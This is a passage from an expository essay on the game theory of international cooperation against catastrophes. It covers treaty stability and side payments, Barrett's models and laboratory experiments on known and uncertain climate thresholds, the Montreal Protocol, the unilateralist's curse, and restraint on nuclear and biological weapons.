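Caparrós and Finus also report an experiment with treaties. Players could form a team, and each member then proposed a number. The lowest proposal automatically applied to the whole team, so proposing 7 was safe if everyone had joined. Players tried to form a team every time and confirmed it in 90% of cases. The smallest number was then typically between 4 and 7. Requiring unanimity helped because nobody risked doing more than the rest. Governments can't easily copy this, because no treaty can automatically make a country keep its promises, and a country can't recover money already spent on vaccination if another country fails.

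If countries' costs differ, the treaty also has to include payments between them. In the earlier example, averting a catastrophe is worth 10 to each of three countries, and a unit of effort costs 1 in two of them and 4 in the third. On its own, the third country stops when the risk is 40%, although 20% would be best for the group. Cutting the risk to 20% would cost it another 2.77 and benefit it by only 2, so it needs a payment of at least 0.77. The other two each gain 1.31 after their own extra costs, so they can easily afford the payment.

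However, each low-cost country would rather let the other pay. If only one of them signs a treaty with the third country, those two reduce the risk to 25%, and the country outside the treaty gains 1.03 without paying anyone. A treaty is stable if it can give every member at least what that member would get by leaving. The table shows the results of this test, which Caparrós and Finus use, for the example and for a variant with two high-cost countries.

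| | Two low-cost countries and one high-cost | One low-cost country and two high-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a treaty | 40% | 40% |
| Best level of risk for the group | 20% | 30% |
| Total gain from a treaty of all three | 1.84 | 0.41 |
| Gain needed to keep all three in | 2.06 | 0 |
| Result | Two countries sign, and the risk is 25% | All three sign, and the risk is 30% |

In the variant, no country gains by leaving. If the low-cost country leaves, nobody is left to pay the others, and if a high-cost country leaves, its low effort sets the level for everyone. Either way, the risk returns to 40%.

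Caparrós and Finus find that the same pattern holds generally. No treaty that raises the level of protection is stable without payments, because the least willing country would lose by joining. With payments, some useful treaty is always stable. Even a treaty of all countries can last if most are about equally willing and one or two are far more willing than the rest, but treaties tend to gain least in such cases. Caparrós and Finus are optimistic about deals between a few rich countries and many poor ones, which is roughly how donors helped to eradicate smallpox. Their model assumes that a government can deliver more protection once somebody pays for it, as India could in the 1970s. That assumption fails in districts where gunmen are kidnapping vaccinators.

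## Catastrophes averted by total effort, with and without a known threshold

A stable climate is a summation good, meaning that it depends on the total effort of all countries. Other countries can make up for one that keeps burning coal, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to the rest. Disease control is different, because one country that doesn't vaccinate can undo everyone else's work. Most of the harm that economists expect from climate change falls well short of extinction. Losing the Greenland ice sheet, for instance, would raise the sea by two to seven metres over three centuries to a thousand years or more. The models and experiments are therefore evidence about when countries pool enough effort, and they apply to an existential risk only if its incentives are similar.

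### Why self-enforcing treaties achieve little

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, starts from a simple model of gradual climate change. Country *i* cuts its emissions by *q*ᵢ, and *Q* is the total of all *N* countries' cuts. Each unit cut anywhere is worth *b* to every country, and the cost of cutting rises faster the more a country does. Country *i*'s payoff is

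*bQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2.

A country acting for itself stops when its next unit costs it *b*, which happens at *q*ᵢ = *b*/*c*. The countries together would want each to do *N* times as much. With 20 countries and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, the model gives these results:

| | Cuts by each country | Total cuts | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 20 | 19.5 |
| Treaty of three | 3 by members, 1 by outsiders | 26 | 21.5 for members, 25.5 for outsiders |
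| Treaty of all 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 |

The largest self-enforcing treaty, meaning one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, has three members. If a fourth country joined, each member would cut 4 units and the newcomer's payoff would fall from 25.5 to 24. A treaty of all 20 countries would give each of them ten times the payoff of no treaty, but a country that left would gain, because the other 19 would still find it worthwhile to cut 19 units each.

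The result goes back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which used two models. One resembled the example above. In the other, countries faced the same choice repeatedly, so they could punish a defector later by cutting less themselves. This also hurts the countries doing the punishing, so they would be tempted to forgive the defector and start over. Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that countries would still want to carry out when the time came. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

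The number three depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. With other shapes, much larger treaties can last, but Barrett notes that they achieve full cooperation only when the outcome is nearly the same as with no cooperation. In these models, treaties therefore achieve the least when countries have the most to gain from cooperating. The models assume that countries are identical and care only about their own payoffs, and neither assumption is true of real governments. But the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, went much as the theory would predict. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target.

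### A known threshold

Now suppose that climate change also has a threshold. If total cuts fall short of *T*, every country suffers an additional loss *X*. Country *i*'s payoff becomes

*bQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2 if *Q* ≥ *T*, and

*bQ* − *X* − *cq*ᵢ²/2 if *Q* < *T*.

Barrett's example has the same 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, or 30 each. Suppose the catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. If the other 19 each cut 30, the last country gets 150 by doing the same. If it cuts only 1 unit, it saves a lot of money but triggers the catastrophe, and its payoff is 570.5 − 1,000, or about −430. So it cuts 30 too. But if all the others cut only 1 unit, no country would gain by reaching the threshold alone, and each does best by also cutting 1. There are two equilibria in which all countries do the same, one worth 150 to each country and the other about −980. This is a coordination problem, so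 a treaty only has to name the better equilibrium.

If the catastrophe costs each country only 200, the countries would still do better by avoiding it together. But a country that cut only 1 unit while the others each cut 30 would now get about 370 instead of 150, so cooperation would have to be enforced. In this example, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if *X*, the cost to each country, is at least 50, but each country will do its part voluntarily only if *X* is at least about 421. Barrett finds that between those values a treaty fails completely in this example. With a much higher threshold it can succeed, but only in a small part of the range.

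The gap between 50 and 421 exists only because the cuts also slow gradual warming. A country that defects still benefits from the slower warming that the others' cuts bring, which offsets part of its loss from the catastrophe. If the cuts only averted the catastrophe (*b* = 0), the two values would be the same, and coordination would be enough whenever averting it was worthwhile. Surprisingly, then, the side benefit makes cooperation harder. This is good news for measures whose only use is against existential risks, provided that everyone knows how much is needed.

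### Six players and €120

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied this kind of threshold with a game. Six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120 by the end, everybody kept what they had left; otherwise, each player had a 90% chance of losing it all.

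If everyone pays €2 a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player has a 10% chance of keeping €40, or €4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the first leaves each player with five times as much on average, yet only five of ten groups reached the target.

Milinski and colleagues concluded that countries may fail to avert a catastrophe even when they could and would gain by it. Barrett replied that the players failed mainly because they couldn't talk, let alone negotiate a treaty. If all six sign a treaty to pay €20 each and one then withdraws, the remaining five, deciding together, can cut their total payment to €84, or €16.80 each. The player who withdrew can then pay the missing €36 or gamble on the 10% chance of keeping the full €40. Either choice leaves that player with €4 on average, and if the player pays, the other five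 keep €23.20 each. A player who withdraws can therefore expect to keep €4 instead of €20, so nobody withdraws.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on who moves first. Barrett assumes that the treaty's members commit themselves before the outsider decides, on the grounds that international law binds countries to the treaties they sign. If the outsider could commit first to paying nothing, the five would do best to pay €24 each. They would each keep €16, more than the €4 they would average by gambling, and the outsider would keep all €40. The five are also taking a serious risk. If they pay €84 in total, the outsider gains nothing by paying rather than gambling. Even if they pay slightly more, the world survives only if the outsider calculates correctly. It is hard to imagine governments deliberately cutting their efforts against a catastrophe to make a neighbour contribute.

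Barrett's simpler point, that talking helps, has experimental support. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students in Germany play a version of the game with only a 50% chance of losing everything. A computer chose the payments in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, everyone paid the same. In the others, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, so when players began choosing their own payments, the poor had €28 left and the rich €40. Some groups could also make two non-binding announcements during the game of how much they intended to pay.

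| | Groups that reached the target without pledges | Groups that reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In total, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine, so the evidence that pledges help is only suggestive. The incentive to cooperate was also much weaker than in Milinski's game. For equal players, full cooperation was worth €20 and giving up was worth €17. For the poor in the unequal groups, splitting the remaining cost evenly was worth no more than giving up.

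Early contributions by the rich seem to have mattered a great deal. In the first free round, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each paid about €20 in total, while in the failed groups the rich had paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more during the free rounds.

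### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The real climate has no known threshold like the €120 one. The Copenhagen agreement of 2009 named a limit of 2°C of warming, but no physical law puts the danger there. Barrett cites research on past climates that puts the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That range runs from the atmospheric concentration of the late 1980s to one higher than any in human history.

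Suppose the 20 countries know only that the threshold lies between 550 and 650, with every value equally likely. They need total cuts of 650, or 32.5 each, to be completely safe. The last unit costs a country about 32.5, gives it back 1 in slower warming, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That unit is worth its cost only if 1% of *X* is at least 31.5, so *X* must be at least 3,150. When everyone knew the threshold, an *X* of 421 was enough, because any country that cut less would have made the whole loss certain.

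In general, if the threshold lies between *T*₁ and *T*₂, each country will do its part in removing the risk completely only if

*X*/(*T*₂ − *T*₁) ≥ *cT*₂/*N* − *b*.

The left side is the expected damage from doing one unit less, and the right side is what the country saves. The table shows how the required damage changes in the example.

| Where the threshold lies | Damage at which the group should remove all risk | Damage at which each country will do its part |
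|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

With a damage of 1,000 and a threshold somewhere between 550 and 650, the only equilibrium has every country cutting 1 unit, as if there were no threshold. The catastrophe is then certain, although each country would be over a thousand units better off if together they cut enough to rule it out. Because the threshold is uncertain, the countries would need a way to enforce those larger cuts, whereas with a known threshold they would only need to coordinate.

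Barrett's own table of examples puts the required damage at 8,703 for a threshold between 590 and 610, while the table above puts it at 590. His figure seems to be a mistake, because it conflicts with his formula for each country's best choice. If 8,703 were right, even a tiny amount of uncertainty would ruin coordination, but at 590 countries can still coordinate under a little uncertainty. His main conclusion holds for the wider threshold ranges.

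Uncertainty about the damage matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is known and a catastrophe would make each country lose either 500 or 1,500, with equal probability, countries that judge risks by their average loss will treat it like a certain loss of 1,000. In Milinski's game, players knew the target but not whether missing it would ruin them. The millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000, also had a known deadline but uncertain damage.

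Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested both predictions in the laboratory in 2012, and Barrett reports that the results strongly supported them. Groups coordinated well when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure of the damage, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a 2014 follow-up that varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

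| Threshold, in chips | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

In the model, cooperation collapses when the threshold is so uncertain that a chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. A €1 chip returns 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the threshold is between 145 and 155, the chip also lowers the chance of losing €15 by about ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is twice as wide, that reduction is worth only 75 cents, and a selfish player won't buy the chip. Most groups failed even with the narrow range, where each player had reason to pay if the others did.

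### Finding the threshold in time

Scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are close to a tipping point, which could serve as an early warning. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning would help groups that began without knowing the threshold. Their 240 participants in Australia played a game much like Milinski's, in which failure cost each player 90% of their remaining money. Twice during the game, players also stated what total the group should aim for and how much they would each contribute. Some groups knew the target was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

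| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $124 | 70% |

The vague warning made little difference, but the precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. With ten groups per version, though, the rise from 30% to 70% could still be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, even though it cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. At the average payment, groups that received the precise warning still had about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

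This is discouraging for real climate policy, where a warning that arrives close to the threshold leaves less time to act and makes action more expensive. The players in the experiment still had five rounds left, in which each could contribute up to $20, and contributing late cost them nothing extra.

Pledges are also less reliable when the threshold is uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with a known threshold, players' proposals for the group, their pledges and their payments were closely aligned. With an uncertain threshold, players pledged less than they proposed and paid less than they pledged. The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on national pledges, which add up to less than its temperature goals require.

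Governments can pay for research into where the threshold is. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute, and who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Being able to buy this information makes groups succeed more often if it is cheap, but less often if it is expensive. Nobody should pay more for it than a contribution costs, because they could contribute instead. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk. This favours publishing climate research freely, though a model of people copying one another is only a rough guide to how governments behave.

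### If the stakes were unlimited

Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change could justify almost any expense. In his "dismal theorem", the probability of ever larger catastrophes doesn't fall fast enough to offset how bad they are, so the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that if this were true, each country's own gain would also be infinite, because even a small share of an infinite benefit is infinite. Every country would then mobilize its whole economy against climate change whatever the others did, and treaties would be unnecessary.

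No country behaves like this. The theorem assumes that losses can be infinitely bad. Barrett cites Kenneth Arrow's objection that people would then put an infinite value on their own lives, which they don't. Barrett's model assumes finite losses instead.

Finite losses can still restore coordination if they are large enough. If cuts do nothing except avert the catastrophe, then by the condition given earlier, the damage to a country must be at least 2*N*(*T*₂ − *T*₁)/*T*₂ times what it spends. With 193 identical countries and a threshold range whose width is a quarter of its upper end, this multiple is about 100. Extinction would cost the United States about $3,400 trillion, as in the asteroid example, so it would do its share even if that cost $35 trillion, more than a year of its GDP. If crossing the threshold brought only a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, it would do its share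 only up to about $35 billion.

An uncertain threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to preventing catastrophes that are survivable or unlikely to kill everyone, which is how most researchers see climate change. It is a much smaller obstacle when extinction is the probable result. This calculation depends on governments weighing such losses correctly, but their spending on other existential risks suggests that they don't.

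### How the ozone treaty changed the incentive to join

Barrett jokes that countries could solve the climate problem by building a doomsday machine that set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases, so that everyone knew the threshold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, created a similar incentive. Its members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Barrett argues that these trade restrictions turned protecting the ozone layer, ordinarily a prisoners' dilemma, into a coordination game.

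In the example of gradual climate change, if all 20 countries are each cutting emissions by 20 units and one leaves while the rest carry on, the leaver gains 180.5. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner reduces a country's payoff by 25, a country alone outside the treaty loses 19 × 25 = 475, so it would rather join. But the first country to join also loses 475, because it gives up trade with everyone else. A country gains from joining only once at least 14 others are in.

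A minimum participation clause gets countries past that point. If the treaty takes effect only when 15 countries have ratified it, the early ones risk nothing by signing, and once it takes effect the rest have a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. It took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

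Without a clause like this, even a very effective safeguard can fail to get started. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies protection that works only once enough participants pay for it. When almost nobody is taking part, making the protection more effective doesn't help it spread, because a lone participant bears the cost without activating it.

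The clause doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Suppose the treaty has no trade restrictions and takes effect only if all 20 countries join. If one refuses, the other 19 can drop the treaty and get 19.5 each, or go ahead without it and get 181.5 each. They would go ahead, so the threat of dropping the treaty wouldn't deter the holdout. The penalty for staying out comes from the trade restrictions.

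Members also have to be willing to impose the restrictions, which reduce their own trade too. This was fairly easy for ozone, because the restrictions covered a small group of chemicals and products, and without them production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Almost everything countries trade involves greenhouse gas emissions, so equally strong measures for the climate would disrupt far more of the economy. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy when used for the climate, and recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, including some on individual gases. In 2016 governments did this for one group of greenhouse gases, the hydrofluorocarbons used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by adding them to the Montreal Protocol.

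## Catastrophes averted by restraint: nuclear and biological weapons

On Vision of Earth, Harack classed a ban on dangerous biological research as a weakest-link good, and the arithmetic seems to support him. Let *h*ᵢ be the harm that country *i*'s research does to the world, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the most harmful programme determines how much everyone suffers, total harm is

max(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ).

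Now measure safety instead, with *s*ᵢ = 1 − *h*ᵢ. The world's safety is

1 − max(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ) = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ),

which is the weakest-link rule. Any harm that depends only on the worst offender turns into a weakest-link good once you describe it as safety.

A country that stops vaccinating against polio puts its own children at risk and gains only the money it saves, whereas a country that secretly develops a biological weapon may gain an advantage over its rivals. That advantage is largest when all the rivals obey the ban. This difference in incentives is a good reason for Barrett to treat mutual restraint as a separate class.

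### What a violator gains

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to run a secret weapons programme. Each programme adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 1,000, so each programme gives both countries an expected loss of 10. If only one country has the weapon, it gains 8 and its rival loses 18. If both have it, neither gains or loses from the weapons themselves.

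A country that is sure its rival is complying will comply too, because cheating would gain it 8 and cost it 10. If it is sure the rival is cheating, it will build the weapon, because that avoids a loss of 18 at a cost of 10. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the rival cheating. It builds the weapon if

18*q* + 8(1 − *q*) > 10,

which is true whenever *q* is above 20%. Two countries that would both prefer a world without the weapon can therefore both end up building it, because each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other already has.

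Now suppose that being the only one with the weapon is worth 15. A country then gains 5 by cheating even if it is sure its rival will comply. Both build the weapon and each loses 20, although neither would have lost anything if both had complied. The countries now face an enforcement problem, whereas with an advantage of 8 they face a coordination problem and mainly need to reassure each other.

Distrust does less damage to disease eradication than to weapons bans, because a government still has reason to protect its own people from a disease even if it expects other countries to fail. But a government that expects others to break a weapons ban has a reason to break it too, which increases the danger for everyone. AI Impacts expects similar fears to drive governments into a race for superintelligent AI.

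### When only some countries stop

Under the weakest-link rule, restraint by most countries is worthless if one refuses. That is a good description only if a single programme makes the catastrophe almost certain. Suppose instead that country *i*'s research has a probability *p*ᵢ of causing the catastrophe in any given year, and that the risks are independent. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

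| Who does the research | Total risk in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten countries, each with a 1% risk | 9.6% |
| Five of those ten | 4.9% |
| Nine countries with a 1% risk and one with a 10% risk | 17.8% |
| Only the country with the 10% risk | 10% |
| Only the nine countries with a 1% risk | 8.6% |

If ten countries have equally risky weapons programs and half of them stop, the total risk almost halves. But if one country's program is ten times as dangerous as each of the others, persuading that country to stop does more good than persuading the other nine. Governments negotiating a ban therefore need to know which countries create the most risk, not just how many countries are involved.

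Independent risks follow the summation rule. If country *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of causing the catastrophe in a given year, and *r*ᵢ = −ln(1 − *p*ᵢ), the chance of getting through the year safely is *e* to the power −(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ), so only the total matters, as with emissions. For small risks, *r*ᵢ is almost the same as *p*ᵢ. The weakest-link rule becomes a good approximation when each risk is close to certainty. If ten countries each ran a 90% risk, the catastrophe would still be 99.999% likely after five of them stopped.

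Partial restraint also looks less effective over long periods. At an annual risk of 9.6%, the catastrophe comes after about ten years on average, and at 4.9% after about twenty. Even one remaining country with a 1% annual risk has a 63% chance of causing it within a century. Scouras (2019) similarly argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war becomes nearly certain over enough years if its annual likelihood never falls. So when half the countries stop, they mostly gain time, which they could use to develop vaccines or persuade the rest to stop.

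### Five laboratories with good intentions

Research can also endanger everyone even when nobody wants a weapon. In 2011, scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets. Supporters and sceptics of the work could both sincerely claim to be preventing a pandemic. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, reports that many scientists thought the work was necessary for developing a remedy in case the virus mutated naturally. Sceptics feared that the virus would escape or that somebody malicious would engineer a similar one.

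Such disagreements are dangerous when each person can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all care only about the common good and can each go ahead with some initiative alone. They show that if each person follows their own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

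Suppose five laboratories each discover how to make a virus more contagious and must decide whether to publish. They estimate the value to the world at −8, −5, −3, −1 and +2, and the true value is −3. The laboratory that estimated +2 publishes, and the other four keep quiet. The average estimate is exactly right, but the most optimistic laboratory determines the outcome. Armstrong (2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

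The next table assumes that each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging whether publication would do good or harm, independently of the others.

| Rule for publishing | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a useful result comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory can decide | 41% | 99.999% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

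Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. The EA Forum wiki lists ways to do this, including deciding as a group, talking to the others first, and a norm of deferring to them. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. The table suggests one reason, since a unanimity rule would suppress 41% of useful results. The case for conformity is stronger for existential risks than for science in general, because somebody can publish a suppressed discovery later, while extinction is permanent. The laboratories all read the same papers, so their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, which would make a vote less reliable than the table suggests.

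The unilateralist's curse is easier to solve than an arms race. The optimistic laboratory has the same goal as the other four, so it has good reason to listen when they disagree. A government that wants a weapon already knows that its rivals object, so hearing their objections again is unlikely to change its mind.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Scouras argues that nuclear war is not an existential risk. Fallout is limited in space and time, and few scientists seem to think that a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would kill everyone. He thinks a war could still kill billions and set civilisation back centuries. Survivors might repopulate the Earth without ever regaining what humanity had lost, so his conclusion is better supported if existential risk means only extinction than if it also includes permanent losses of this kind. Nuclear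 weapons still provide the longest record of countries holding back from something catastrophic.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. AI Impacts, drawing on Barrett's book, attributes this to a taboo. Nuclear powers have fought countries without nuclear weapons without using their own, even when doing so would have helped militarily. They would have had to weigh the military benefit against the damage to their reputation and, at worst, the end of the taboo and a nuclear war. Between nuclear powers, fear of retaliation also discourages use, as does the fact that nobody could drop a nuclear bomb on a city in secret.

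It is hard to tell how much of this was luck. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without any. At 5% a year, that chance would have been under 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but we can't use it to tell a fairly dangerous world from a safe one. Expert estimates vary too widely to settle the question. Scouras describes a 2005 survey that asked 79 people how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world in the next ten years, and the answers ranged from 0 to 100%. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war over Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser later put it at no more than one in a hundred.

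Countries have also largely stopped testing nuclear weapons. They carried out about 2,000 tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and only about ten acknowledged ones in the next 25 years. The treaty isn't in force, because several countries, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. But a worldwide network of sensors detects the shaking from large underground explosions. The current dispute is about smaller ones. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States alleges China carried out a banned test in 2020, while China says it honours its moratorium.

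The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is meant to limit how many countries have nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A world with nine nuclear powers is still probably a good deal safer than one with twenty, whereas the weakest-link rule implies that those four made everybody else's restraint pointless.

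The five recognised powers have been less willing to give up their own weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that at the treaty's review conference in spring 2026, the five worked together to remove from the draft text specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, though they disagreed about much else. The conference still failed, as the previous two had. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards.

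These conferences decide by consensus, so a single member can block a final text, as the United States did in 2015 and Russia in 2022. The weakest-link rule therefore describes the negotiations much better than it describes the danger. The treaty stays in force even when a conference fails to agree on a text.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior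 scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin then acknowledged it in 1992.

The obvious explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted an advantage over countries that were complying. Suspicion may have contributed too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main organisation, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no sign of a programme. If his suspicion was typical, an earlier visit might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme. But it would not have done so if Soviet leaders mainly wanted an advantage, because it would have confirmed that they had one.

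CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) concedes that the convention has no formal verification system, but argues that it has partly succeeded. Biological weapons haven't become as widespread as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. Another reason may be that the weapons act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. Without inspections, the number of known programmes is only a lower limit on the actual number, as it was in the 1980s.

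Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. By the end of August 2026 the group had agreed on about 93.5% of its draft report, at least informally.

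That figure overstates how close the group is to creating an inspection system. The passages on verification mostly concern what a further working group should discuss, and members disagree about whether the new group's work could lead to anything legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports a disagreement about trade, in which some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help somebody make a weapon. The current group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions. Its last five working days are 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it agrees on everything, the immediate result will be more talks about verification.

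### What inspections add

Other countries can watch a spacecraft launch, estimate emissions from fuel use and find polio in sewage, but they can't easily tell a country that has no banned weapons from one that has hidden them well. A country that breaks a weapons ban also has a strong incentive to hide the violation, whereas one struggling to eradicate a disease has reason to report its cases and ask for help. Biological weapons are especially easy to hide because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons.

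Inspections don't have to be perfect to help. In the earlier example with an advantage of 8, a country builds the weapon if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to be cheating. Suppose it starts at 30%, and inspectors visit the rival and find nothing. If they would have caught a cheat half the time, the probability that the rival is cheating falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 18%,

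and the country complies. If they would have caught a cheat only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 28% and the country still builds the weapon. The American objection of 2001 therefore depends on how often inspectors would catch a biological programme. Nobody has good figures for that, but a country with a few days' warning can destroy a bacterial culture much more easily than it can move a missile silo.

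If a country gains from cheating even when its rival complies, reassurance isn't enough and inspections have to lead to penalties. With an advantage of 15, cheating brings a net gain of 5. A penalty of 20 would deter it if the chance of detection were above 25%, but at 10% the penalty would have to exceed 50. Large penalties are hard to impose on a great power that can veto UN Security Council resolutions. Weaker countries are easier to punish, as the attacks on Iran show, but bombing facilities that were open to inspectors may make other governments less willing to let inspectors in.

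### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, leaving both countries to rely largely on their own intelligence. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors could check. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia has proposed keeping to the treaty's limits for another year, and at the NPT conference Russia and China urged the United States to consider the proposal.

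The United States and Russia have about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, so a new agreement between them would cover most of the weapons. The United States wants China to join as well. China replies that its arsenal is much smaller, and its director-general for disarmament said in April that China had no interest in the American proposal for multilateral talks. The United States has an incentive to insist, because a treaty with Russia alone would limit American weapons while leaving China, its other nuclear rival, free to build. Two countries could therefore remove most of the world's warheads, but the United States is unwilling to do so unless China takes part.

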